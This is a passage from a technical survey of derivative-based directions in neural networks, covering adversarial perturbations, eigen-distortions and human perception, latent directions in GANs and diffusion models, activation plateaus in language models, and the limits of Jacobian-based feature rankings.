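Which measure matters depends on how M is used. Someone who keeps only the top few eigenvectors needs those to be right. An RFM uses the whole matrix to measure distance, and for standard normal inputs the average squared distance is twice the trace of M. With a share of 2 per cent, irrelevant directions therefore contribute 98 per cent of the average squared distance in the next round. This is still an improvement on setting M to the identity, which gives a single relevant direction out of 10,000 a share of only 0.01 per cent.

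Dandi and colleagues' proposition applies to gradients averaged over new inputs. It does not cover RFMs, which average the gradients over their training inputs, on which the fitted function depends.

### Directions an architecture favours before training

A network's directions also depend on its architecture, the arrangement of its layers. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) looked for the directions along which image networks of a given architecture most readily separate classes. They fixed one input and averaged ∇f∇fᵀ over many random sets of initial weights, instead of fixing the weights and averaging over inputs. The eigenvectors of this average are their estimate of these directions, and computing them requires no training data.

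Pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values, cause much of the preference. In a simplified linear model, the average matrix is diagonal in the basis of spatial frequencies. Each frequency's eigenvalue is proportional to the square of how strongly the pooling filter passes it, so the network is more sensitive to some patterns than to others even before training.

To see whether this affects learning, the researchers built data sets of small images whose two classes differed along a single direction, with strong noise in all the others. Most of the networks fitted the 10,000 training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was high for some directions and poor for others. Plain logistic regression did better. Without pooling, the differences between directions largely disappeared. When the researchers built the data sets from the preferred directions instead,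 test accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last.

Two experiments used real photographs from CIFAR-10. One added a faint pattern that encoded the class to every training image, then tested a ResNet-18 on unaltered images. A pattern along the first preferred directions made the network ignore most of the useful features, and test accuracy was very low. A pattern along the last ones did almost no harm. The other experiment reversed the order of the preferred directions in every image, a rotation that loses no information. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly but did much worse on test images.

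These results mostly concern data without mislabelled examples, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues leave open what happens when classes overlap. The results are still a reason to compare a trained network's top directions with those of untrained copies. If a direction also ranks first before training, its high rank afterwards is weak evidence about the data. Training several architectures on the same data is a further check, but they could agree because they all learned the same shortcut, such as the coloured star.

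## Tests that move the input along the top directions

Derivatives describe infinitely small changes, so finding out what a top direction does requires moving the input a finite distance along it. The natural baseline is a step of the same length in a random direction. For small steps, the top direction moves the output farther by construction, so an experiment is more informative if it measures something the derivatives don't contain, such as whether people notice the change, whether a classifier changes its answer, or whether the direction has a similar effect on other inputs.

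### The distortions people should notice most and least

Berardino and colleagues used image networks as models of human vision. They assumed that the visual system turns an image x into responses f(x) plus random noise of equal strength in every response. The Fisher matrix for these responses is JᵀJ, and it sets a lower bound, proportional to 1/√λ, on the smallest detectable step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. If people's thresholds are a fixed multiple of this bound, the threshold along an eigenvector with 100 times the eigenvalue is a tenth as high.

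"Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations" added the top and bottom eigenvectors, which it calls eigen-distortions, to six photographs. On each trial, an observer saw the original and the distorted photograph for one second each and chose the more distorted one. The strength of the distortion varied over 120 trials, and the threshold was the strength at which the observer was right 75 per cent of the time. A model's score was the logarithm of the ratio of its bottom-direction threshold to its top-direction threshold, averaged over photographs and observers. A high score means that people see distortions along the model's top direction much more easily than distortions along its bottom direction. The baseline was white noise, because a model that compares raw pixels is equally sensitive to every direction.

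Ten observers viewed distortions from six layers of VGG16, an image classifier. The top directions of deeper layers were easier to see, but their bottom directions generally were too, so early layers matched human vision better. The deepest layer tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some image changes have no first-order effect on it, whether or not people can see them.

The computation may also have made some bottom directions too visible. Each round of the iteration that finds them multiplies a component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − λ/λ₁. If λ is a thousandth of λ₁, halving that component takes about 700 rounds. Stopping early would leave in components that the model is sensitive to, and people may see them too.

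In a second experiment, 19 observers tested models that Berardino and colleagues had fitted to human ratings of distorted images. On held-out ratings, the correlation was 0.86 for a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters and 0.82 for a 12-parameter model of early vision that adjusts its responses for local brightness and contrast. But the small model did much better than the network on eigen-distortions. The network also did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16, which had not been fitted to the ratings.

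A model can therefore make accurate predictions on ordinary distortions and still be most sensitive to the wrong directions. But the test covers only two directions per photograph, and it measures whether people can see a change, not whether the change means anything to them.

### Distortions on which models disagree

Two models can have the same top and bottom eigenvectors but differ in between. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, look for the distortions that best separate a set of models. If dₙ(u) = ‖Jₙu‖ is model n's response to a small distortion u, the principal distortions are the two unit vectors u and v for which

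log(dₙ(u)/dₙ(v))

varies most across the models. The ratio cancels the overall scale of each model's output. With two models, A and B, the solutions are the top and bottom eigenvectors of the generalised problem J_AᵀJ_Av = λJ_BᵀJ_Bv, and larger sets need a numerical search.

The first comparison was between the 12-parameter model of early vision and three simplified versions of it. Random distortions gave all four models similar ratios, as expected in high dimensions, where a model usually responds about equally to any two random directions. The ratios differed more between models for the principal distortions.

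The researchers then scaled each pair of distortions so that a given model was equally sensitive to both. If the model matches human vision, both should look equally strong. Judged by eye, they were roughly equal for the full model and for the simplest one, which doesn't adjust for brightness or contrast. For the two intermediate models, one distortion was obvious and the other invisible.

The full model also did best in Berardino and colleagues' threshold measurements, but the simplest model did worst. The results may disagree because each photograph provides only one ratio, which a poor model can match by chance. Feather and colleagues suggested measuring human thresholds for the principal distortions but did not do so.

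They also compared several layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured areas, and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth ones. The same difference appeared in three newly trained copies of each network.

The researchers tested whether the distortions affect classification by adding them to 72 photographs at lengths of up to 1, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a length of 1 is a typical change of only 0.0026 per pixel value. The distortions tended to change the more sensitive network's labels but not the other network's. This is a useful check because the researchers had computed the distortions from inner layers, not from the labels.

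Including networks trained on images with altered textures made little difference, and the principal distortions still separated AlexNet from ResNet-50. When adversarially trained networks were included, the distortions instead separated them from standard networks. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour and shading around edges.

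### One perturbation for many photographs

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) looked for a single perturbation that changes a classifier's predictions on most images. They stacked the Jacobians of a hidden layer at 64 photographs into one matrix and searched for the input change with the largest effect.

If they had measured the input and output changes by Euclidean length, the answer would be the top eigenvector of the averaged JᵀJ. Instead, they limited the change in each pixel value to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255 and measured the output change by the sum of the tenth powers of its entries. Their version of power iteration keeps only the signs of the input entries in each round, so nearly every pixel value in the result changes by exactly +10 or −10.

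They added the perturbations to 50,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the predicted class changed. The 64 photographs came from this set but are too few to affect the results. The table shows the best perturbation from each network.

| Perturbation computed from | Changed predictions in VGG-16 | In VGG-19 | In ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | 60% | 47% |
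| ResNet-50 | 39% | 38% | 44% |

The VGG-19 perturbation worked better on the other two networks than their own perturbations did. A perturbation computed from only sixteen photographs changed 56 per cent of VGG-19's predictions. An earlier method needed about 3,000 photographs to reach similar rates.

Khrulkov and Oseledets give no figures for random perturbations. The right baseline would be a random pattern of +10s and −10s, which has the same maximum change and Euclidean length as theirs. However, perturbations of the same size computed from four layers of VGG-19 changed between 33 and 60 per cent of its predictions, so the effect clearly depends on direction.

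The singular value was a poor guide to which layer to use. One VGG-16 layer had a singular value of 6,283 and another had 1,166, but their perturbations changed 50 and 52 per cent of predictions, respectively. The outputs of different layers are in different units, so these singular values aren't directly comparable.

### Why a shared direction exists

Let g be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a rival class. To first order, the shortest step that changes the prediction has length g/‖∇g‖ and points against the gradient of g. A step along another direction v must be 1/|cos θ| times as long, where θ is the angle between v and the gradient.

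For a random direction in a 224-by-224 colour image, this factor is typically about 390. If v has a cosine of −0.1 with the gradients at many images, a step of ten times the shortest length is enough for all of them. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves lower bounds on the number of inputs for which steps along a given set of directions can fool a two-class network. The bounds depend on the same two quantities, the distance g/‖∇g‖ and the alignment of the directions with the gradients.

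The gradients at different images seem to be related. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues attribute shared perturbations to correlations between different parts of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), they concluded that the same low-dimensional subspace contains, for most images, a direction roughly perpendicular to the boundary near that image. When the gradients lie mostly in such a subspace, C has a few dominant eigenvectors.

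A dominant eigenvector v is not enough on its own to explain a shared perturbation, because v and −v have the same score under C, while a fixed perturbation has only one sign. In a linear two-class network, adding v can push inputs towards only one class, so it can change only the predictions for the other class. With 1,000 classes, almost any large perturbation can push an input towards some other class. The survey also describes evidence that positively curved boundaries explain shared perturbations better than flat boundaries do.

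Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that their perturbations transfer between networks because they resemble edges, which many networks detect in their early layers. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) likewise says that lower layers detect edges and textures common to many data sets and convolutional networks. It adds that perturbations shared across images transfer to new models and data sets better than those made for single images. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) builds on the singular-vector method to find sparse perturbations.

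The transfer is weaker between different kinds of architecture. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies that found limits to applying perturbations designed for convolutional networks to vision transformers. Feather and colleagues' results suggest one reason. When they compared a vision transformer with EfficientNet, a convolutional network, the distortion that affected the transformer more contained a grid with cells the size of the patches the transformer divides its input into.

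### Latent directions in image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a latent vector of random numbers into an image. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, looked for the latent directions that change the image most. They measured image changes with LPIPS, a distance that approximates human judgements of similarity and is computed from the early layers of an image classifier. The matrix they analyzed is JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of those layers' activations with respect to the latent vector.

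In every GAN tested, the eigenvalues fell by 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. Moving BigGAN's input along the top eigenvectors changed the object's size, distance or head direction, while moving it along lower-ranked ones changed the background or shading.

Testing only random directions would hide how much the eigenvalues differ. The variance of the squared response across random directions is only 2/(n + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues, where n is the latent dimension. For BigGAN, which has 256 latent dimensions, this ratio is less than one per cent, so most random directions seem about equally effective.

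Wang and Ponce also tested whether the same directions recur across the latent space. They took the eigenvectors at one latent vector, measured the squared response along each of them at a second latent vector, and correlated the logarithms of these responses with the logarithms of the second vector's own eigenvalues. The average correlation was 0.93 for BigGAN and 0.64 to 0.73 for the original latent spaces of two StyleGAN models. A high correlation shows that the same directions tend to have large or small effects throughout the space. The top eigenvector can still differ from point to point, because eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues can mix without much effect on the correlation.

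In a test of whether people notice and understand the changes, 185 participants viewed images from four GANs. In each trial, five images changed along the same direction. The last three rows of the table include only participants who saw a change.

| | Top 10 eigenvectors | Random directions outside the top 15 | Bottom 10 eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Average reported size of change | 70.3% | 66.8% | 61.5% |
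| Similarity of the five changes (1 to 9) | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of describing the change (1 to 9) | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

The steps along the top eigenvectors were 5 to 10 times shorter than the others, so these directions had a far larger effect per unit of length. The changes they caused were also slightly more similar across images, but participants found these changes no easier to describe than those along the random directions. Wang and Ponce conclude that the eigenvectors are interpretable, but the comparison suggests that a high rank adds little to interpretability, at least once the step is large enough to make a visible change.

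A separate experiment shows that the lower-ranked directions add little variety. Wang and Ponce searched a GAN's latent space for images that strongly activate particular units in AlexNet. Searching only 500 of the 4,096 latent dimensions did not reduce the activations they reached.

### Top directions of a denoiser

A diffusion model's denoiser takes a noisy image and predicts the clean one. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, explain what its Jacobian means. If the noisy image is x = tx₀ + (1 − t)n, where x₀ is the clean image and n is standard normal noise, an ideal denoiser predicts the average clean image given x. Its Jacobian is

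J = t/(1 − t)² · Cov(x₀ | x),

where Cov(x₀ | x) is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x. The top eigenvectors of J are therefore the main ways in which the clean image could still vary. For example, suppose t = 0.5 and the images are normally distributed. A direction along which they have variance 1 has an eigenvalue of 1, while one with variance 0.01 has an eigenvalue of only 0.02.

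Graikos and colleagues compared three image generators using 100 photographs at each noise level. They estimated Jv from steps of length 1. The generators that produced better images had larger eigenvalues, although their denoising errors were nearly the same. In the published examples, moving the input along the top eigenvectors changed the stronger generators' predictions more, and in more meaningful ways, than the weakest generator's.

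Three models are too few to show that large eigenvalues improve the images, so the researchers also changed the training. Training the denoiser to respond more strongly along its own prediction error improved image quality, as did training it to respond less to irrelevant directions. Doing both improved quality the most.

### Moving a direction from one image to another

*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* differentiates the denoiser with respect to activations in its middle layer. Applied to single face images, this method found directions that open or close the eyes or raise the eyebrows. In the paper's examples, the same directions caused similar changes in other faces. Random directions of equal length made only minor changes at small scales and degraded the image at larger ones, but the paper compared them with principal components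 of the activations, not with the Jacobian directions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, measured transfer with human evaluators. An edit succeeded if it made the intended change and left unrelated parts of the image alone. Their method, LOCO Edit, restricts the edit to one region:

1. Choose a region, such as the eyes, and compute the top five singular vectors of the Jacobian for that region of the predicted clean image.
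2. Compute the top five singular vectors for the rest of the image.
3. Take one direction from step 1, subtract its components along the directions from step 2, and add the result to the noisy image.

| Method | Success of local edits | Success on other images |
|---|---|---|
| Top directions for the middle layer (Pullback) | 32% | 14% |
| Top directions for the predicted noise | 37% | 24% |
| LOCO Edit | 80% | 91% |

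The first two methods don't target a region, so their low scores may reflect unwanted changes elsewhere in the image rather than a lack of effect. In a separate check, LOCO Edit worked less well without step 3.

The second method has another problem. Diffusion models often predict the noise rather than the clean image, and the two predictions add up to the noisy input after scaling. If the noisy image is √α times the clean one plus √(1 − α) times the noise, the Jacobian of the predicted noise is

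(I − √αJ)/√(1 − α),

where J is the Jacobian of the predicted clean image. If J is symmetric and the eigenvalues of √αJ lie between 0 and 1, this reverses the ranking, so the top directions for the noise are the ones that change the clean image least. Differentiating with respect to a middle-layer activation avoids the reversal, because the noisy input stays fixed and the two Jacobians differ only by a constant factor.

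Chen and colleagues also report that the denoiser remains nearly linear for steps as long as 40. Their evidence has the same weakness as the linearity test in *Neural Expansion*, because the true image and the linearly predicted one both include the starting prediction. The visible edits grew smoothly with step length, which is better evidence.

### Effect, meaning and transfer

A direction can change the output strongly without meaning anything to people. Khrulkov and Oseledets' perturbations change half of a classifier's predictions while altering each pixel value by less than 4 per cent of its range. In *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026), the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix looked like high-frequency noise for models of two areas of the visual cortex, V1 and V4. A version of the matrix that emphasises the variation in natural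 images gave edge-like patterns for V1 and broader ones for V4.

This suggests that the top directions are easier to interpret when the analysis favours changes that occur in real images. A well-trained generator already favours such changes, because moving its latent vector a moderate distance usually produces another plausible image. This may also be why Wang and Ponce's participants could describe random latent directions as easily as the top ones. A classifier's pixel space is not limited to plausible images, and most directions in it look like noise.

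A visible effect is not enough to show that a direction has a specific meaning. The Jacobian-lens swaps counted as successful only if the model gave the answer implied by the new concept, whereas the Gemma steering examples relied on one person's reading of the text.

Whether a direction transfers from one input to another depends on what the inputs have in common. Chen and colleagues found that their directions still worked despite moderate differences in position and shape, but a direction for editing eyes did almost nothing to images without eyes. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced the Pullback method, reports that the local directions at different denoising steps are similar when the training images are aligned, as in collections of centred faces. The geometry of the latent space can also change between less similar images. *Hessian Geometry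 of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) divides a diffusion model's latent space into regions, with abrupt changes in the Fisher matrix at their boundaries. A direction that works reliably throughout one region may therefore have a different effect in the next.

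## What rankings by derivative leave out

Moving inputs along the top-ranked directions tests only those directions, so it can't reveal ones the ranking missed. Derivatives can miss a direction whose effect begins only after a long step. Eigenvectors can mix features that aren't perpendicular, and no single eigenvector can represent a feature that follows a curve. A direction's low ranking also doesn't show whether the network is right to ignore it.

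### Effects that begin only after a long step

Let f = 0.1x₁ + 10·ReLU(x₂ − 1). At the origin the gradient is (0.1, 0), so x₁ ranks first and x₂ has zero sensitivity. But a step of length 2 along x₁ changes the output by 0.2, while a step of the same length along x₂ changes it by 10. Averaging sensitivity over inputs corrects the ranking only if enough of them lie beyond x₂ = 1.

Language models also have nearly flat regions, which Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) called activation plateaus. In *Interim research report*, they rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small while keeping their length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees for activations from real text, but started changing immediately for random vectors with the same mean and covariance.

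They also reported that the plateau was shorter towards another real activation than in a random direction, which suggested that the model was especially sensitive to meaningful directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation x towards another activation y is y − x, so each perturbation partly removed the original activation. When they used differences between two unrelated activations instead, real activations had almost the same effect as random vectors with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note that he is less confident in the original result on sensitive directions. Later work still supports the existence of the plateaus.

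In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the cause of these plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They gradually changed the activation at the final word of one prompt into that of another, for example from "The house was big" to "The house was in". For some pairs the output stayed close to its starting value (the plateau) and then switched abruptly, while for others it changed steadily. Holding the outputs of the feedforward blocks constant removed the plateaus, but doing the same for attention had little effect. The Jacobians of the feedforward blocks were largest at the switch.

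The switch also became sharper as more layers separated the change from the measurement. The chain rule may explain this, since the effects of successive layers multiply. If each layer multiplies a small change by 0.8 on the plateau and by 1.25 at the boundary, ten layers multiply it by 0.11 and 9.3, an 87-fold difference. *Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that these plateaus, or stable regions, appear to be much larger than the regions in which a ReLU network is exactly linear.

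Larger models show the same pattern. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved along circles through pairs of activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and measured how fast a later layer's activation changed. They usually found a barrier, a stretch where the later activation changed quickly, between two activations from real text but not between two artificial ones, even when the artificial ones had the same mean and covariance as real ones. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 or higher in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

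Real activations lie mostly on the plateaus, so the average C includes few derivatives taken at the boundaries between them. Sampling more text therefore may not improve a derivative-based ranking.

### Comparison with directions optimised for a large step

A method called MELBO searches for the direction in which a step of fixed length moves a later layer's activation farthest, instead of using derivatives at the starting point. If plateaus made local derivatives useless, MELBO's directions should work much better than singular vectors.

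Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), compared the Jacobian's top singular vectors with MELBO on Qwen3-14B. They added each method's vectors to the model's activations and measured the effect on seven sets of test questions. The singular vectors did about as well as MELBO when measured by the logits of the first answer token, but MELBO had a modest advantage when the model wrote full answers. Finding the top singular vectors for a pair of layers took only about 15 forward passes, a fraction of the computation MELBO needs.

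Similar scores don't show that the two methods found the same directions, and this is only one model. But evidence from more models also suggests that first-order predictions hold for finite steps. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tested the Jacobian lens's token vectors in 19 language models. In 18 of them, for at least 92 per cent of words, adding the word's vector halfway through the model made that word the top candidate. The derivatives also predicted how the scores of all the other words would shift, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words.

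These results are compatible with plateaus if a plateau weakens the response in most directions by a similar factor. The derivatives are then too small to predict the size of a large change, but they can still rank directions correctly. The ranking fails when one direction is much flatter than the others at the starting point, as x₂ is in the ReLU example.

### Features that are not perpendicular

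Researchers call a property of the input that a network represents a "feature", and the network often represents it along one direction of its activations. Feature directions can lie at any angle to each other, but eigenvectors of C with different eigenvalues are perpendicular.

Suppose a network responds equally to two features, with unit directions u₁ and u₂ that are 60 degrees apart, and that

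C = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ.

Since u₁ · u₂ = ½, multiplying C by the sum and the difference of the features gives

C(u₁ + u₂) = 1.5(u₁ + u₂) and C(u₁ − u₂) = 0.5(u₁ − u₂).

The eigenvectors are therefore the sum and the difference, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and neither is a feature. The sum ranks above both features because a step along it affects both. Each feature has a mean squared sensitivity of 1 + ¼ = 1.25. The low eigenvalue of the difference doesn't mean that the network has one strong feature and one weak one.

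With equal sensitivity to both features, the eigenvectors are their sum and difference at any angle θ other than 90 degrees, with eigenvalues 1 ± cos θ, so making the features almost perpendicular doesn't solve the problem. Unequal sensitivity helps. If the features are 89 degrees apart and u₁ has twice the weight of u₂ in C, the top eigenvector is only about one degree from u₁.

C alone doesn't determine the features, because different sets of gradients can give the same C. One network might have the gradient √2·u₁ at half of its inputs and √2·u₂ at the other half. Another might have u₁ + u₂ at half of its inputs and u₁ − u₂ at the other half. Both networks have the C above. A plot of the individual gradients would distinguish them, but averaging the outer products discards that information.

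### More features than dimensions

Adding a third feature in the same plane, 60 degrees from each of the other two lines, makes C equal to 1.5 times the identity matrix. The network is then equally sensitive to every direction in the plane, so C no longer ranks them. In general, C has only d perpendicular eigenvectors, so it has the same limit as the Local Interaction Basis.

Language models may represent far more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) restates this idea, known as the superposition hypothesis. Researchers look for such features with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary.

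Active features then produce small unwanted signals along the directions of inactive ones. A network that computes with many features at once should suppress these signals while still responding to the features themselves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by fitting the response to a perturbation v as an increasing function of

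w₁|u₁ · v|ᵖ + w₂|u₂ · v|ᵖ.

If p is 2, the sum has the same form as vᵀCv, so it can't favour more directions than there are dimensions. If p is above 2, a mixture of two features has less effect than their individual sensitivities would suggest.

Researchers perturbed activations near the start of Gemma 2 9B along pairs of directions and measured how large each perturbation had to be to leave the plateau.

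| Type of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO directions | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

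The result for matched prompts held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. But the effect is small. With equal weights and p = 2.42, an even mixture needs a step only about 6 per cent longer than either direction alone, compared with 41 per cent if p were infinite. The true effect could be larger, because the tested directions may only approximate the model's features. In a small network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the features' true directions, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

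A high p isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Sparse alternatives to eigenvectors

Sparse methods can represent more features than dimensions because their dictionary vectors don't have to be perpendicular. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, however, learns only from the activations and takes no account of what the network does with them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, added the Jacobian to the training:

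1. Train one autoencoder on the inputs of a feedforward block and another on its outputs, each with at most 32 active features per token.
2. Compute the Jacobian from the active input features to the active output features.
3. Penalise the sum of the absolute values of its entries, along with the autoencoders' reconstruction errors.

Because step 3 sums absolute values, the penalty favours features with a few strong connections over mixtures with many weak ones. A sum of squares would not have this effect. For example, rotating the pair of entries (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41 but leaves the sum of squares at 1. Using only the active features makes the computation possible. With 32,000 features at each end, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token, but only 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them link active features.

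In models with up to 410 million weights, the method produced much sparser Jacobians than ordinary autoencoders, with only slightly worse reconstruction and similar interpretability scores. The Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the sparsity.

Farnik and colleagues also checked whether the derivatives predict the effects of larger changes. They lowered an active input feature by 1, where a typical value was 2.5. For 97.7 per cent of the pairs of input and output features, the derivative predicted the size of the change in the output almost exactly. The penalty pushes most derivatives towards zero, so this probably shows mainly that pairs with a derivative near zero also had little effect at that distance. The result doesn't conflict with the evidence for plateaus, because it covers a single block and plateaus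 build up over many layers. It also leaves out inactive features, whose derivatives the method sets to zero.

The method works on one feedforward block at a time, and Farnik and colleagues left a proper interpretation of the strongest connections to future work. Sparse dictionaries may also miss part of what a model responds to. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from autoencoder features and found that these activations lacked the plateaus seen around real activations, even when the features had more realistic statistics and geometry. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim found that autoencoder features always had more effect than directions drawn uniformly at random, but not always more than the covariance-matched baseline.

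The Jacobian lens's token vectors don't have to be perpendicular either. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) interprets other directions using sparse sums of these vectors, like the sums of concept vectors described earlier. Such sums can separate overlapping concepts, but only those that correspond to tokens.

### Features that follow a curve

Suppose a network represents the day of the week as a position on a circle in two dimensions of its activations, and the output depends only on the angle. The gradient points along the circle, so it points up at one position and sideways a quarter of the way round. Averaged evenly over a circle of radius 1, C is ½ times the identity matrix in that plane and zero elsewhere. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the plane, but any two perpendicular directions in it are equally valid eigenvectors, and C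 doesn't show that the activations lie on a circle. The two equal eigenvalues could also suggest two independent features, although the output depends on one number.

Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. By changing activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found that the models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve and uses this curve to determine when to start a new line.

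A top singular vector computed separately at each input can follow a curve as it turns. But even if a smooth curve fits the activations, the model may not use the points between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly between neighbouring ones. The norm of the Jacobian to a late layer had seven minima, one at each day.

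The researchers then tested whether the space between two weekdays represents the time of day. Moving halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along the difference between late and early times, with its component in the circle's plane removed, changed it by one to two hours. Activations from real text also formed seven clusters once they subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

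The low sensitivity at the weekdays is weaker evidence for seven separate states, because part of it came from the scores of the weekday tokens themselves, and Gupta and colleagues say the cause of plateaus is still unclear. Days are also naturally discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might give a different result.

### Information that a network wrongly ignores

A direction with a singular value of zero may be irrelevant to the task, or the network may have failed to learn that it matters. C describes only the network, so if the network computes f = x₁, C is the same whether the correct answer is x₁ or x₁ + x₂.

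An image classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs, so most input directions have no first-order effect on its logits. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied which larger changes to an image also leave the logits unchanged. They built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and only some of these, the logits, determine the class.

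Researchers combined one image's logits with another image's outputs that weren't used for classification, then ran the network backwards. The results looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first, so the object shown could change completely while all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. The network's ImageNet error rate was 29.5 per cent, close to the 30.4 per cent of an ordinary ResNet-18, so the effect wasn't due to an unusually poor classifier. A gradient search found similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, though their logits matched only approximately.

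Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence about it. Once a few features are enough to predict the label, the network can leave the rest unused. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers and trained the main network to prevent this.

A smaller top singular value is not always an improvement, because a network can become too insensitive. Adversarial training aims to stop small changes from altering the prediction, even though some of them should. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the true label but not the prediction.

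Derivatives can help find ignored content if one also supplies a meaningful change to look for. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) starts from one image and moves towards an image of another class, removing the component of each step that lies along the gradient. The classifier is still confident of the original class at the end of the path. Its confidence also stays close to 1 along the straight line back to the starting image, so the ignored region is much larger than a single point. Metamers are different inputs that a system treats as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used them in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) to show that networks and biological sensory systems ignore different things.

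### Repairs and their limits

Integrating derivatives along a path can recover an effect that is invisible at the endpoint. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which give input i the score

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where x′ is a chosen baseline input. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates the method with f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The derivative at 2 is zero, although f rises from 0 to 1 along the way. The derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the total change.

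The score depends on the baseline. If the baseline were 1.5, the output would be flat along the whole path and the score would be zero. The original paper's claim that its axioms single out integrated gradients was also wrong. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes published counterexamples and gives other sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods.

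A more basic limit for finding directions is that the path covers only one displacement. Multiplying the Jacobian averaged along the path by x − x′ gives exactly f(x) − f(x′), but the same average can give the wrong change for any other step. For f = x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the average gradient is (½, ½). It gives the correct total change of 1, but it also gives a change of ½ for a step from the origin to (1, 0), where f is still zero.

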